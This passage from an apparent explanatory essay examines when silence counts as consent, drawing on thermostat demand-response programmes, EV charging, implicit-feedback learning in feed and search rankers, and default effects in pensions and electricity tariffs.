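Part of this link may be simple arithmetic. Suppose one household changes its thermostat once a day and another once a month, at random waking moments and for reasons unrelated to any event. With 16 waking hours in a day, the first household has about a 17% chance of changing it during a three-hour event, and the second about 0.6%. An operator that counted every change as an override would conclude that the first household disliked events and the second would tolerate almost any of them, though neither had reacted to the heat.

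An operator could apply the same remedy that SMUD's evaluators apply to electricity. It would measure how often the same households lower their setpoints at the same hours on hot days without an event, and subtract that from the rate during events. Some of the link would probably remain, since some people change their thermostats often because they are sensitive to temperature, which makes their habits hard to separate from their comfort. But if a household seldom touches its thermostat on any day, the operator learns very little when it leaves the thermostat alone on an event day.

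Many households leave their thermostat settings alone. Méndez, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, followed 1,263 Californian thermostats over nine years and found that 63.4% belonged to a group that used only the factory schedules and barely varied the temperature between them. The group's setpoints did not drift over the years or show a detectable response to the pandemic in 2020, when many people were suddenly at home all day. Méndez and colleagues recommend new factory schedules for these households and direct control by the utility unless they opt out. The study didn't measure overrides during events, but people who left their settings alone throughout 2020 would probably also do so on a hot August afternoon. The operator could then rely on the load reduction but would learn almost nothing about what temperatures these households find comfortable.

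The study also identifies a small group, 3.2% of the sample, who let their homes get much colder in winter and hardly use cooling even in summer. Méndez and colleagues consider them excellent candidates for automated events, with a low risk of overrides. Kane and Sharma warn that people who save energy may already keep their homes at the edge of what they can bear, so that an event makes them extremely uncomfortable. Both could be right if people in this group endure the discomfort without overriding.

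### Who the silent households were

Guidehouse's evaluation of AC Rewards is unusual because it included surveys of participants soon after particular events, three of the 15 that Xcel called in the summer of 2020. Each event lasted four or six hours and raised setpoints by 4°F after two hours of pre-cooling. Of 220 respondents, 97 (44%) knew that an event had taken place, and 44% of those 97 said they had opted out. Guidehouse assumed that nobody who was unaware of the event had opted out, which gives the overall rate of 20% in the table.

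On the same assumption, about seven in ten of the people who stayed in the event either thought there hadn't been one or didn't know. Some of this is good news for Xcel, because people who were home for a four-hour event and didn't notice it can't have found it unbearable, and people who were out weren't there to feel it. However, the assumption is shaky. In the Oregon trial of small seasonal changes, about a third of those who had noticed nothing still reported overriding the thermostat, though they had weeks to do so rather than one afternoon.

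Guidehouse also sent a "placebo" survey on a day without an event, a comparison the Oregon survey lacked. Of 83 respondents, 13 (16%) said there had been an event. If 16% of the people who didn't notice a real event also said there had been one, the true noticing rate was about a third rather than 44%. Between a third and a half of the placebo group also reported a change in comfort (the evaluation gives two figures), so much of the discomfort people report after real events may have other causes.

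Most of those who opted out learned of the event because their home got warmer, not through a notification. Among those who knew about the event and stayed in it, most had noticed a change in comfort, but a majority did nothing to feel better. An operator would most like to understand these people, since they could have overridden the event and chose not to. They may have found the heat mild, wanted to help the grid or felt that it was too late to bother. The end-of-season survey suggests that their patience had limits. People rated their discomfort much higher looking back on the whole summer than they had just after single events, perhaps because repeated events wore them down or because they mostly remembered the bad ones.

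### Water heaters and car chargers

With other appliances, feedback is weaker or comes later. A warming room becomes unpleasant gradually, so people can object before it is intolerable. But a water heater with a tank can stay off for hours while the stored water remains hot, and the household notices nothing until someone runs out in the middle of a shower. By then the event may be over, leaving nothing to override. A month without complaints mainly shows that the tank was large enough for that month's showers. A guest or a new baby could suddenly make the tank too small, and nothing in the record would have indicated this.

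Drivers notice even less when a programme changes their car's charging times, since most don't care when it charges as long as it is ready in the morning. The operator's record also depends heavily on how it defines an interruption. Arizona Public Service's *SmartCharge Interruptions Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the utility's programme registers an interruption only when someone unplugs the charger and plugs it back in while the car is at home, someone presses "Charge Now" in an app, or other software interferes with the charging schedule.

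That list leaves out drivers who set off with a half-empty battery, even though this may be the clearest sign that the schedule went wrong. A clash between two apps counts as an interruption even if nobody was dissatisfied. A driver who plugs in during an event will find charging paused unless they choose "Charge Now", and may not discover this until the next morning, when pressing the button no longer helps. An interruption rate from such a programme therefore can't be compared directly with an override rate from thermostats.

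### When the thermostat refuses

In August 2026, Kyri Baker of Colorado tried to lower her thermostat to 75°F so that her daughter could fall asleep, but it would not go below 79°F. 98ROCK's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026) reports that she found it annoying to be penalised for helping the grid. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) says the thermostat displayed a warning that she was "not allowed" to lower the setpoint because the regional grid was stressed, though the outlet could not verify the video in which she described the incident.

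The reports differ on which Xcel programme she had joined. 98ROCK names Saver's Switch, which turns air conditioners off and on remotely. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) names AC Rewards, which is a better match for a locked thermostat setting.

Xcel Energy had already provided for such a lock in the AC Rewards terms for Minnesota that it filed with South Dakota's regulator in 2019. The terms distinguish voluntary events, which customers can leave at any time, from mandatory events, which they can't. Xcel may call a mandatory event only after a grid alert shows that it can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) confirms to the regulator that customers cannot opt out of mandatory events. But the enrolment page that EnergyHub runs for the same programme says customers can "opt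 out of any event, any time". Google's page for Xcel customers with Nest thermostats says that Xcel may call "critical" events, but also that customers will always remain in control.

Xcel first used the lock in Colorado in 2022, when a power plant outage coincided with hot weather. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that 22,000 customers lost control of their thermostats for hours, and that some described indoor temperatures as high as 88°F. Tony Talarico, who tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house, did not know this could happen.

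When overrides are blocked, comfortable and uncomfortable homes leave the same record, so the absence of overrides doesn't show whether households tolerated the event. A system that learned only from successful overrides would rate that afternoon in 2022 as the best-tolerated event in the programme's history. A log of refused attempts would be more useful, although it would still miss everyone who read the warning and didn't try.

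Older air conditioner switches have no thermostat setting for households to override. Denver7 also reported that a woman in Greeley, Colorado, thought her air conditioner had broken when her house reached 80°F, and paid $99 for a repair visit. The technician found nothing wrong, and she later remembered that she had signed up for Saver's Switch a decade earlier. She had reported her discomfort to the repair company rather than to Xcel.

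Even when overrides work, an operator can make its customers look more tolerant by removing those who object. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) explains that the company tracks opt-outs and may change the terms for customers who abuse them, or remove those customers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 households override 80% of events and the other 900 override 5%, for an overall rate of 12.5%. Without the 100, the rate drops to 5%, though no remaining household is more comfortable than before. Removing them makes sense for a company that pays for load reduction, but the two rates describe different groups of people.

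### What households agreed to

Operators can reasonably answer much of this by saying that they don't have to rely on silence. Participants joined voluntarily, and the utility pays them. Austin Energy offers $75 per enrolled thermostat and $30 a year, according to the City of Austin's *Austin Energy's Power Partner Thermostat program boosts enrollment incentives* (2026), and Xcel offers $100 and $25 in Colorado. Events are also rare. SMUD caps them at 15 a summer and called only six in 2025. The 2022 lock was the first in the six years of AC Rewards, and Xcel describes such measures as a last resort before rotating power cuts, which would leave people with no air conditioning. O'Connor also notes that federal law requires demand response to be a quantifiable and reliable resource. An operator can't promise that if everyone is free to leave when the grid needs them most.

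Signing up is better evidence than doing nothing. In SMUD's surveys, fewer than 18% of respondents were dissatisfied with any of 18 aspects of the programme, and only 6% of those on the ordinary tariff thought they were unlikely to stay. A household that knows the terms and accepts the money has made a choice that still applies on a hot afternoon.

But many people don't know the terms. Guidehouse surveyed 54 customers who had recently joined AC Rewards. Only 10% expected events at the hours the website gave, and over half expected a change of two or three degrees when the actual change was four. A partner or parent may have signed the household up, or the sign-up may have been ten years ago. The payment also hardly depends on how any one event feels. The annual $25 comes to about $1.67 for each of the 15 events in 2020, which lasted four or six hours, whether the household was out or at home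 trying to get a child to sleep.

Operators could accept less certain savings and let households keep the right to override changes. Seattle City Light's *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* promises that the utility will never override a customer's decision to opt out and will change the temperature by only one to three degrees. Baker pointed out that the programme is optional and asked only for an easier way for households with infants or elderly people to opt out.

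## How feed rankers learn from clicks and from posts passed over

A utility that logs its thermostat adjustments can at least count how many people changed the setting back. A social network records every post it places in a feed, but the reader may have closed the app before reaching most of them. When someone doesn't interact with a post, engineers have to establish whether that person saw it before they can ask what the person thought of it.

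### Turning a log into training data

Each time someone opens a feed, the software logs which posts it sent, in what order, and what the person did next. Engineers turn every pairing of a person and a post into one training example. It contains facts known beforehand, such as the author and what this person has liked in the past, and a label for what happened, such as 1 for a like and 0 for no like. Training adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The new model then ranks the next batch of posts, and people's reactions to those go into the next round of training.

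The zeros, which mark actions a user didn't take, matter as much as the ones, because a model trained only on posts that people liked would predict a like for everything. In a ranker like X's, which estimates the probability of fifteen actions for each post, scrolling past a post without reacting can supply many zeros at once. The zeros for liking and replying count against the post, while those for blocking and reporting count slightly in its favour.

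A post can also be labeled 0 for very different reasons. Suppose a friend's post about a new job is fortieth in the feed and gets a 0 because the reader didn't click on it. The reader may have stopped at the thirtieth post, read the news and not cared, or been pleased for the friend and scrolled on.

### A weak "no" for everything untouched

One widely used way of handling the zeros comes from *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, in which Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from the viewing records of about 300,000 set-top boxes. They couldn't collect ratings, so they had only r, the amount of each programme that a household had watched. Watching 70% of a programme gives r = 0.7, and watching it twice gives r = 2.

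Hu and colleagues derived two quantities from r. The preference p is 1 if the household watched any of the programme and 0 if it watched none. The confidence c sets how much weight that 1 or 0 gets:

c = 1 + αr

The constant α controls how fast confidence rises with viewing, and a value of 40 worked well. An unwatched programme has a preference of 0 with a confidence of 1. A programme watched to the end has a preference of 1 with a confidence of 41, and one watched twice has a confidence of 81.

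The model represents each household and each programme by a list of numbers, up to 200 of them in the tests. To predict a preference, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training looks for the lists that minimise

Σ c × (p − predicted p)²

over every pairing of a household and a programme, plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for a programme the household never watched. The squared error is 0.64, and with a confidence of 1 that is also the cost. If the model predicts 0.2 for a programme the household watched to the end, the squared error is the same but the cost is 41 times as high, at about 26. It is therefore cheap for the model to contradict an untouched programme's 0 when households with similar habits watched it. Those contradictions become the recommendations.

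The researchers trained the model on four weeks of viewing, then looked at which programmes each household watched for the first time in the fifth week. The table shows how far down the recommended list those programmes were on average. The top of the list is 0%, and a random order would average 50%. The second row and the last two rows use lists of 100 numbers.

| Method | Average position in the list |
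|---|---|
| Most popular programmes first | 16.5% |
| Amount watched treated as strength of preference | 13.4% |
| Programmes similar to those already watched | 10.7% |
| Preferences of 0 or 1, all with equal confidence | 10.5% |
| Preferences of 0 or 1, with varying confidence | 8.6% |

Separating preference from confidence made a clear difference. A household may watch its favourite film once and a tolerable series every week, so the amount it watches is a fair measure of how confident we can be that it likes a programme at all, though a poor measure of how much.

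Hu and colleagues had to adjust even the amount watched, because people leave televisions on. They halved the value of the third programme in a row on the same channel and reduced the fifth to almost nothing. A thermostat that holds an override for 20 hours has the same problem, and a similar discount would suit it.

This model counts an unplayed programme as a weak "no", whereas the thermostats that label quiet hours "comfortable" count silence as a "yes". Silence is only mild evidence in either case, but the opposite interpretations make sense because people touch a thermostat mostly to object and play a programme mostly because they want it.

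Not watching a programme is weaker evidence of dislike than it may seem. About 17,000 programmes aired in those four weeks, and the average household watched some part of about 100. Suppose a viewer would enjoy 500 of the 17,000, and watches 80 of those and 20 others. Without the viewing records, the chance that the viewer would enjoy a given programme is 2.9%. For an unwatched programme, it is 420 in 16,900, or 2.5%. A model that predicts the viewer wouldn't enjoy an unwatched programme is therefore right 97.5% of the time, but the same prediction would be right 97.1% of the time without the records. A rule for interpreting silence can be very accurate even when the silence adds almost no information, as with a thermostat whose changes are mostly acceptable.

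Hu and colleagues assigned the same confidence level to every programme a viewer hadn't watched, mainly to keep the computation manageable. They acknowledge that the viewer may not have known about the programme, may have been watching a favourite on another channel, or may not have been interested, and that each case might need its own confidence level.

Treating all unclicked results as equally bad can harm personalised search. If someone clicks the third of ten results, nothing in the training data then favours the second over the ninth, though the second was probably ranked higher for good reason. Bennett, Shokouhi and Caruana (2015), in *Implicit Preference Labels for Learning Highly Selective Personalized Rankers*, found that models trained this way often reordered results with no measurable gain, and risked making them worse. Their method gives some weight to a prior order among the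 unclicked results. On the logs of three commercial search engines, it kept 85% to 95% of the benefit of personalisation while reordering the results of far fewer searches.

### What searchers looked at before they clicked

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes to find out which unclicked search results they had seen. The students used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The first phase used Google's own rankings and produced usable eye-tracking data from 29 students. In the second phase, with 16 more students, software between the browser and Google left the results unchanged for one group, swapped the top two results for another, and reversed the order of the whole page for a third. None of the students suspected any manipulation.

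Students looked at the first two results about equally often and at later results less. Their attention dropped sharply after about the sixth result, where the screen ended and they had to scroll. A result in ninth place often had no click because nobody had looked at it. This effect is called position bias, and later methods for correcting click data build on evidence like this.

Position also affected which results people clicked among those they had seen. The first result received far more clicks than the second, though both got similar attention. On the swapped pages, when independent judges rated the second result better than the first, students clicked the first but not the second 10 times, and the second but not the first 7 times. When the first was better, the counts were 15 and 1. The researchers attribute this to trust in Google's ranking. The counts are small, but the difference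 was statistically significant, and correcting for whether people looked at a result would not remove it.

Students who saw the results in reverse order clicked on ones that the judges rated lower, so a click also depends partly on how poor the other results on the page are.

Joachims and colleagues therefore recommend using clicks to compare results on the same page. If a student clicks the first, third and fifth results, the third was probably better than the second, and the fifth better than the second and fourth. People mostly read down the page, so they have probably seen the results they skipped, which makes a missing click good evidence. These comparisons agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time in the first phase, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. A missing click is weaker evidence about the result just below a click, which students looked at only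 about half the time.

Even a page with no clicks could be informative if the search engine recorded what the student did next. In the second phase, about 40% of searches produced no click. When a student then reworded the search and clicked something, the judges preferred the clicked result to the top two results on the abandoned page in about 84% of comparisons. A search engine records the reworded query, but a thermostat doesn't record when someone switches on an electric heater instead of changing the setpoint.

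In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out a drawback of comparing clicked results with skipped ones. People can skip only results above the one they click, so every comparison contradicts the existing order, and a ranker trained on these comparisons tends to reverse the list. Their alternative uses the probability that the person looked at a result at all.

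### Counting clicks per viewing

Exposure means that a person saw an item, as distinct from the system having placed it on the page. The method of Joachims and colleagues, inverse-propensity weighting, gives each click more weight the less likely exposure was. (The propensity is the probability of exposure.)

Let s be 1 if a person sees a post and 0 if not, and let w be 1 if that person would click on seeing it and 0 if not. A click requires both:

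click = s × w

If q is the probability that someone sees a post in that position, the expected value of s is q, so the expected number of clicks is q × w. Dividing each click by q removes the effect of position:

expected value of (click ÷ q) = (q × w) ÷ q = w

On average, the weighted clicks equal the clicks the post would have received if everyone had seen it. The calculation doesn't require knowing which people saw the post or why someone didn't click, because a missing click adds zero to the sum whatever the reason. But q must be greater than zero, because weighting can't correct for a post that nobody had a chance to see.

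Suppose a network shows two posts 100 times each, one usually near the top of the feed and the other further down.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Placements | 100 | 100 |
| Times seen | 80 | 20 |
| Clicks | 16 | 8 |
| Clicks per placement | 16% | 8% |
| Weight of each click | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 20 | 40 |
| Clicks per viewing | 20% | 40% |

A looks twice as good as B in the raw counts, but among people who saw the posts, B did twice as well. A ranker trained on the raw counts would keep B near the bottom, where few people see it, so the next log would again show few clicks for B.

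The correction makes the estimate noisier, since one extra click raises B's estimated rate by five percentage points and A's by 1.25. With 100 placements each, the standard error is about 14 points for B and 5 for A, so B's lead of 20 points could easily be luck. With 1,000 placements each and the same rates, the lead would almost certainly not be luck.

A common remedy is clipping, which caps the weights by treating every exposure probability below some threshold as equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, B's estimate falls from 40% to about 27%. The clipped estimate is biased towards the raw counts but less erratic.

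Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks. A ranker that ignored exposure hardly improved with more clicks, because the added clicks had the same bias. The weighted ranker kept improving and approached the performance of one trained on complete human judgements. On small datasets, the ranker that ignored exposure did better, though clipping the weights reduced the gap.

They then trained both versions on 21 days of clicks from a live search engine for scientific articles. They blended the two rankers' results on the same page and recorded which ranker's results drew more clicks. The weighted version won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102. It also beat the engine's hand-tuned ranker by 87 to 48, with 83 ties.

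### Where exposure estimates come from

The number of viewings was given in the example, but in practice a company has to estimate it. The most direct way is to move results around. The top result might get a click in 30% of searches when it is first and in 6% when the engine moves it to tenth. If its appeal hasn't changed, people see tenth place about a fifth as often as first. For a week, Joachims and colleagues swapped the live engine's top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. After some smoothing, they estimated that the least visible position had about 12% of the top position's exposure. Some people get a worse page because of the swaps, but only a small share of searches has to include one, and the estimates then apply to all the ordinary searches.

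A company can avoid deliberate swaps if its rankings already vary. When it tests two rankers on different groups of users, the same item often appears in different positions, and engineers can compare its click rates in each position. In a feed, they mostly have to compare different people, because a network might not show anyone the same post twice. X removes posts that the person has already seen or that it has already sent in the same session.

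Some developers calculate the weights directly from the share of clicks at each position. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) used weights of this kind, which rise from 1 at the top of the page to 2.51 in tenth place. This method is simple, but top results also get more clicks because they tend to be better, and click shares alone can't separate quality from exposure.

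No method can separate how often people see a post from how often they click once they see it unless posts move between positions. Suppose a post always appears in tenth place and gets a click in 8% of placements. It might be that 20% of people see it and 40% of those click, or that 80% see it and 10% of those click. Both produce the same log, however long it is. Similarly, a thermostat company could not tell from a lack of feedback alone whether households were content or unaware.

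*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) works out when two-tower models, which companies often use, can separate an item's appeal from the effect of its position. One part of the model (a "tower") scores the item's appeal from its content, and the other scores the effect of its position. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a probability of a click. If each item only appears in one position, raising a position's score by any amount and lowering the appeal scores of the items there by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

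Items don't all need to appear in every position. If one item appears in both first and second place, and another in both second and third, together they link all three positions. The model can also compare different posts with similar features, such as one in first place and one in fifth, provided that similar features imply similar appeal.

These conditions are harder to meet when the existing ranker is good, since a good ranker keeps the best items at the top. Earlier researchers had noticed that two-tower models got worse as the ranker that collected the clicks got better. Hager and colleagues conclude that a good ranker doesn't by itself make the model worse if the model describes people's behaviour correctly, but that it amplifies any errors that depend on where items appear. No model describes people perfectly, so the second case is probably the usual one.

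It also matters whether exposure is overestimated or underestimated. If 40% of people had actually seen post B, its true rate would be 20%, the same as A's, and B's lead would come entirely from the mistaken estimate of 20% exposure. In their simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating low exposure did little harm and usually still beat ignoring the problem, while underestimating it could be damaging. Underestimating is riskier because it gives a few stray clicks on an obscure post a lot of weight, while overestimating leaves part of the old bias in place.

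The largest public test gave less encouraging results. The Chinese search engine Baidu released records of 1.2 billion search sessions, along with experts' ratings of about 400,000 query-page pairs. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) estimated exposure in four ways and got similar results, all showing much higher exposure for the top positions. Correcting for exposure made the models better at predicting clicks but did not consistently improve their rankings by the experts' ratings. A formula that matches words in the query to words on the page, without using any click data, beat every model trained on clicks.

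The researchers suggest several explanations. Experts rated many pages that were too poor to reach the first page of results, so the models had never trained on anything like them. The experts may also have valued different things from the people searching. The correction estimates what people would click if they saw everything, and it may do that well without matching an expert's view of what is useful, or even the searcher's own view an hour later.

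### Viewing time and skips

Correcting for exposure accounts for posts that people never saw, but not for posts they saw and enjoyed without clicking. Suppose half the people who see a friend's news enjoy it but only a tenth of those tap anything, while a fifth of the people who see a joke enjoy it and half of those tap "like". Then 5% of viewers respond to the news and 10% respond to the joke. A ranker that learned from these responses would put the joke first even if it knew exactly who had seen each post, although a larger share of viewers enjoyed the news.

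Joachims and colleagues show that, with enough data, random clicking errors don't change which ranker comes out best, but only if people are equally likely to click on everything they want. That condition is unlikely to hold on a feed that mixes jokes, news and posts about bereavement.

Viewing time fills part of the gap because it requires no tap, but it is noisy. Joachims and colleagues cite studies in which the time people spent reading news stories indicated interest, and another in which reading time did not indicate whether a search result was relevant, because it varied so much between people and tasks. Video length also affects what viewing time means. Ten seconds is most of a 12-second video but very little of a three-minute one, which is a reason to measure the share watched, as the television model did.

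Viewing time is most useful in apps that show one video at a time, such as TikTok, because the user almost certainly saw each video and the app records how long it played. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that TikTok advises people who want a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app".

They tested that advice with automated accounts, each assigned cooking, fitness or sports betting as its topic. An account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the videos it found, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest after at most two seconds. It never liked or shared anything. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the cooking account's feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

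The researchers tested what skipping could undo by copying a cooking account's viewing history into new accounts and varying how those accounts behaved over the next 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them and 16% for accounts that skipped them. A skip is therefore a real negative signal that takes the viewer almost no effort, but it is ambiguous, because someone may skip a video when they are in a hurry or have seen it elsewhere.

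X's ranker also predicts pauses. X has removed every hand-written feature from it and uses a model derived from Grok, the language model made by X's sister company, to learn what suits each person from their engagement history. Engineers don't have to define what a three-second pause means, and outsiders can't look it up.

X released the code for this ranker on 20 January 2026, after Elon Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubts that partial releases will clarify how the ranker works, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts is unknown.

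### "Not interested"

Most feeds also let people object directly. On TikTok, the "Not interested" button worked better than skipping in the first cooking test. It cut cooking videos to 4.75% of the feed, no more than would be expected in a feed with no history. The accounts watched each cooking video before marking it, so the button had to outweigh the viewing time.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran the experiment five times for each of the three topics. The button worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no clear difference. In a further phase, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and started watching it again.

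| Topic | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

A return here means the account got significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept objecting. For cooking, this may be what a person wants, since tastes change and watching is evidence of the change. Someone trying to give up gambling may not want gambling videos to return.

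The automated accounts were also unusually persistent, pressing the button for every video on the topic, whereas a real person might press it twice and give up. TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, so many people may never find it. Citing earlier research on several platforms, Kaplan and colleagues say people rarely use such controls, but they give no rate.

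People who try to shape their feeds often use the "Not interested" button. In the interviews reported in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants had marked posts "Not interested", while only three had reported a post or user and two had blocked someone. Some found that the platform responded slowly or not at all. Participants also used ordinary actions to influence their feeds, such as liking a post to get more of the same. The paper classes such a like as intentional implicit feedback and one given out of appreciation as unintentional, but the ranker receives the same record in both cases.

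Rare responses can still influence a ranking if they carry a large weight. Suppose a post has a 5% chance of a like, with a weight of 1, and a 0.1% chance of a "Not interested". The "Not interested" would need a weight of −50 to cancel out the like. The Knight First Amendment Institute found that Twitter's old formula did give this response a high weight, and welcomed it because people could then improve their feeds with little effort. Rare responses can also influence a ranking because the ranker uses them to predict how likely people with similar histories are to object, even those who have never pressed the button. A few people who complain can therefore affect what many silent people see, which helps only if the silent people dislike the same things.

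Making the controls more prominent doesn't necessarily improve the feed. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a system that lets people direct their recommendations in conversation, tested for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. One group got only the system's feedback buttons, which adapted to what was on the screen. Clicks on the controls rose by 3.3%, but the quality of the feed did not improve significantly. The full system, which also acted on people's requests, reduced negative feedback. The researchers take that as a sign that people saw less they disliked, though some may have made a request in conversation instead of pressing a button.

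Instagram lets people edit a list of their interests, and *CLEAR* (2026) measured what happens after someone adds one. The researchers switched off parts of the system for randomly chosen users. With all those parts off, many people still got a matching video the same day because the ordinary recommender happened to supply one. The full system raised the share of new interests that got a match by 33.5 percentage points. Searching for videos on the new interest contributed the most, 13.7 points, and forcing one into a top position contributed 11.1, though the split depends on the order in which the researchers removed the parts. Recording a request has little effect if the software keeps choosing from the same pool of videos.

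A ranker can also prompt people for feedback, and seems more likely to get a usable response when it is uncertain. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that compares posts with preferences people have set and displays notifications in the feed that they can respond to. Its eight users gave feedback that the tool could act on in 33.7% of cases when it reported uncertainty about whether a post matched, and in 9.0% when it was confident. About two thirds of the uncertain cases still produced no usable feedback, and study participants are probably more patient than the average reader.

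## Why people keep settings they did not choose

A reader who never presses "Not interested" keeps the feed that the ranking software produced, just as a household that never opens the thermostat's menu keeps the factory schedule. Whether this shows what they want depends on what they would have done with a different default. Researchers can test this by giving similar people different defaults, and they have done so most thoroughly with pensions and electricity tariffs.

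### The same choice with two defaults

In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance firm began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan, a retirement account that workers and their employer both pay into. Employees previously had to sign up, but now they contributed 3% of their salary unless they opted out. Under both arrangements, the firm matched half of what they paid in, up to 6% of salary. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared people hired before and after the change. Goldin and Reck later reanalysed data from the firm in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018) and found that 49.1% of employees took part when they had to sign up and 85.9% when they had to opt out. The two groups were otherwise similar, so the default seems to have determined whether more than a third of them took part.

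*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of choices made under different defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the 38 comparisons where people made a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. But the average is a poor guide to any particular case, because the default clearly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and lowered uptake in two.

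Defaults had more influence on consumer purchases and less on environmental choices, which would include signing up for green electricity. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold environmental preferences more firmly. The environmental result was only borderline in a stricter version of the analysis, so a supplier that makes renewable power the default can expect some effect but can't use these figures to predict its size.

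An electricity trial in Sacramento found one of the largest default effects. The utility SMUD randomly divided households into groups and offered some groups new summer tariffs (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020, *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*). One, a critical-peak tariff, charged $0.75 per kWh between 4 and 7 p.m. on twelve hot days each summer and slightly less than the standard price at all other times. The other, a time-of-use tariff, charged $0.27 per kWh during those hours every working day. For each tariff, SMUD asked households in one group to sign up and told those in another that they would be enrolled unless they declined.

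When the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) offered households time-based electricity tariffs, about 20% signed up, but over 95% of those it enrolled automatically stayed. SMUD had expected 10 to 15% to sign up and only about half of the automatically enrolled households to stay. It had also put much more effort into getting households to sign up, sending them two packets of information, hanging notices on their doors and telephoning them throughout April and May. The households it enrolled automatically got one packet and a postcard. At the end of the second summer, 89.4% of the households that SMUD had put on the critical-peak tariff were still on it, excluding those that had moved.

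If a utility had run only the second version of the trial, it would have seen nine in ten customers keep the new tariff for two summers and could easily have concluded that they liked it.

### What happens after the first year

Automatic enrolment has spread quickly since Madrian and Shea's study. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023) reports that 5% of the retirement plans run by the investment company Vanguard used it in 2005 and 56% in 2021. But its long-run effect on saving looks much smaller than one would expect from the enrolment figures.

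Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (which raises a worker's contribution every year unless the worker opts out) or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting from each employee's first year, as early research did, they estimated an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income. When they followed employees for longer and subtracted the money employees withdrew or forfeited on leaving, the estimate fell to 0.6%.

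Employees who had to sign up for the plan themselves gradually did so, and they raised their contributions faster than employees whom the firm had enrolled. That they hadn't joined in the first few months was therefore only weak evidence that they didn't want to save. As in the thermostat example, where there was a new chance to notice each night, going a long time without acting was stronger evidence of a preference than going a short time.

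Another reason is that people undid the default by withdrawing the money later. Employees who left these firms cashed out 42% of their balances. Someone who accepts the default contribution for two years and then spends the savings looks satisfied with the default in the enrolment records, just as someone who turns on a fan instead of adjusting the thermostat looks satisfied with the temperature. But not every withdrawal meant that someone disliked the default. Employers may close accounts worth less than $1,000 when a worker leaves, and at any given balance, people whom the firm had enrolled were about as likely to cash out as anyone else.

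Choi and colleagues also found a case in which earlier researchers had mistaken silence for acceptance. According to a well-known estimate, about 85% of workers accept automatic escalation when it is the default. But for all but one of the plans behind that estimate, the data ended before the first increase was due, so the estimate mostly counted people who had not opted out yet. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions rose on the due date in 21 plans and found that only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance at Vanguard was higher, at around 60%, perhaps because the date of the increase was more noticeable to employees in the 21 plans. If so, the Vanguard figure partly measures how many people weren't paying attention.

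### Why people stay

People may keep a default because they agree with it. They may also find changing it too much trouble, keep putting the change off, never think about it, take the default as advice, or become attached to what they already have. These explanations lead to different predictions, and the Sacramento trial let Fowlie and colleagues test several of them on the same households.

If effort is the obstacle, people will switch whenever the gain is worth more to them than the trouble. A customer who values the time for a phone call at $5 and doesn't make it must therefore be losing less than $5 by staying. In Sacramento, customers could join or leave a tariff with just a call, a text or an email. Fowlie and colleagues used meter readings from the summer before the trial to work out how much each household would gain or lose on the new tariff if it used electricity as before. These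 amounts had almost no relationship to which households joined or left. If effort were the only obstacle, those with the most to gain would have been the most likely to join, and those with the most to lose the most likely to leave. Of the households that opted out of the critical-peak tariff, 48% would have saved money on it. Effort alone could explain these choices only if people found a phone call implausibly burdensome.

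Effort may matter more for pensions. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which a $250 switching cost is enough to produce the default effect. New employees in the model have little reason to hurry, because they would lose part of the employer's contribution if they left the job early.

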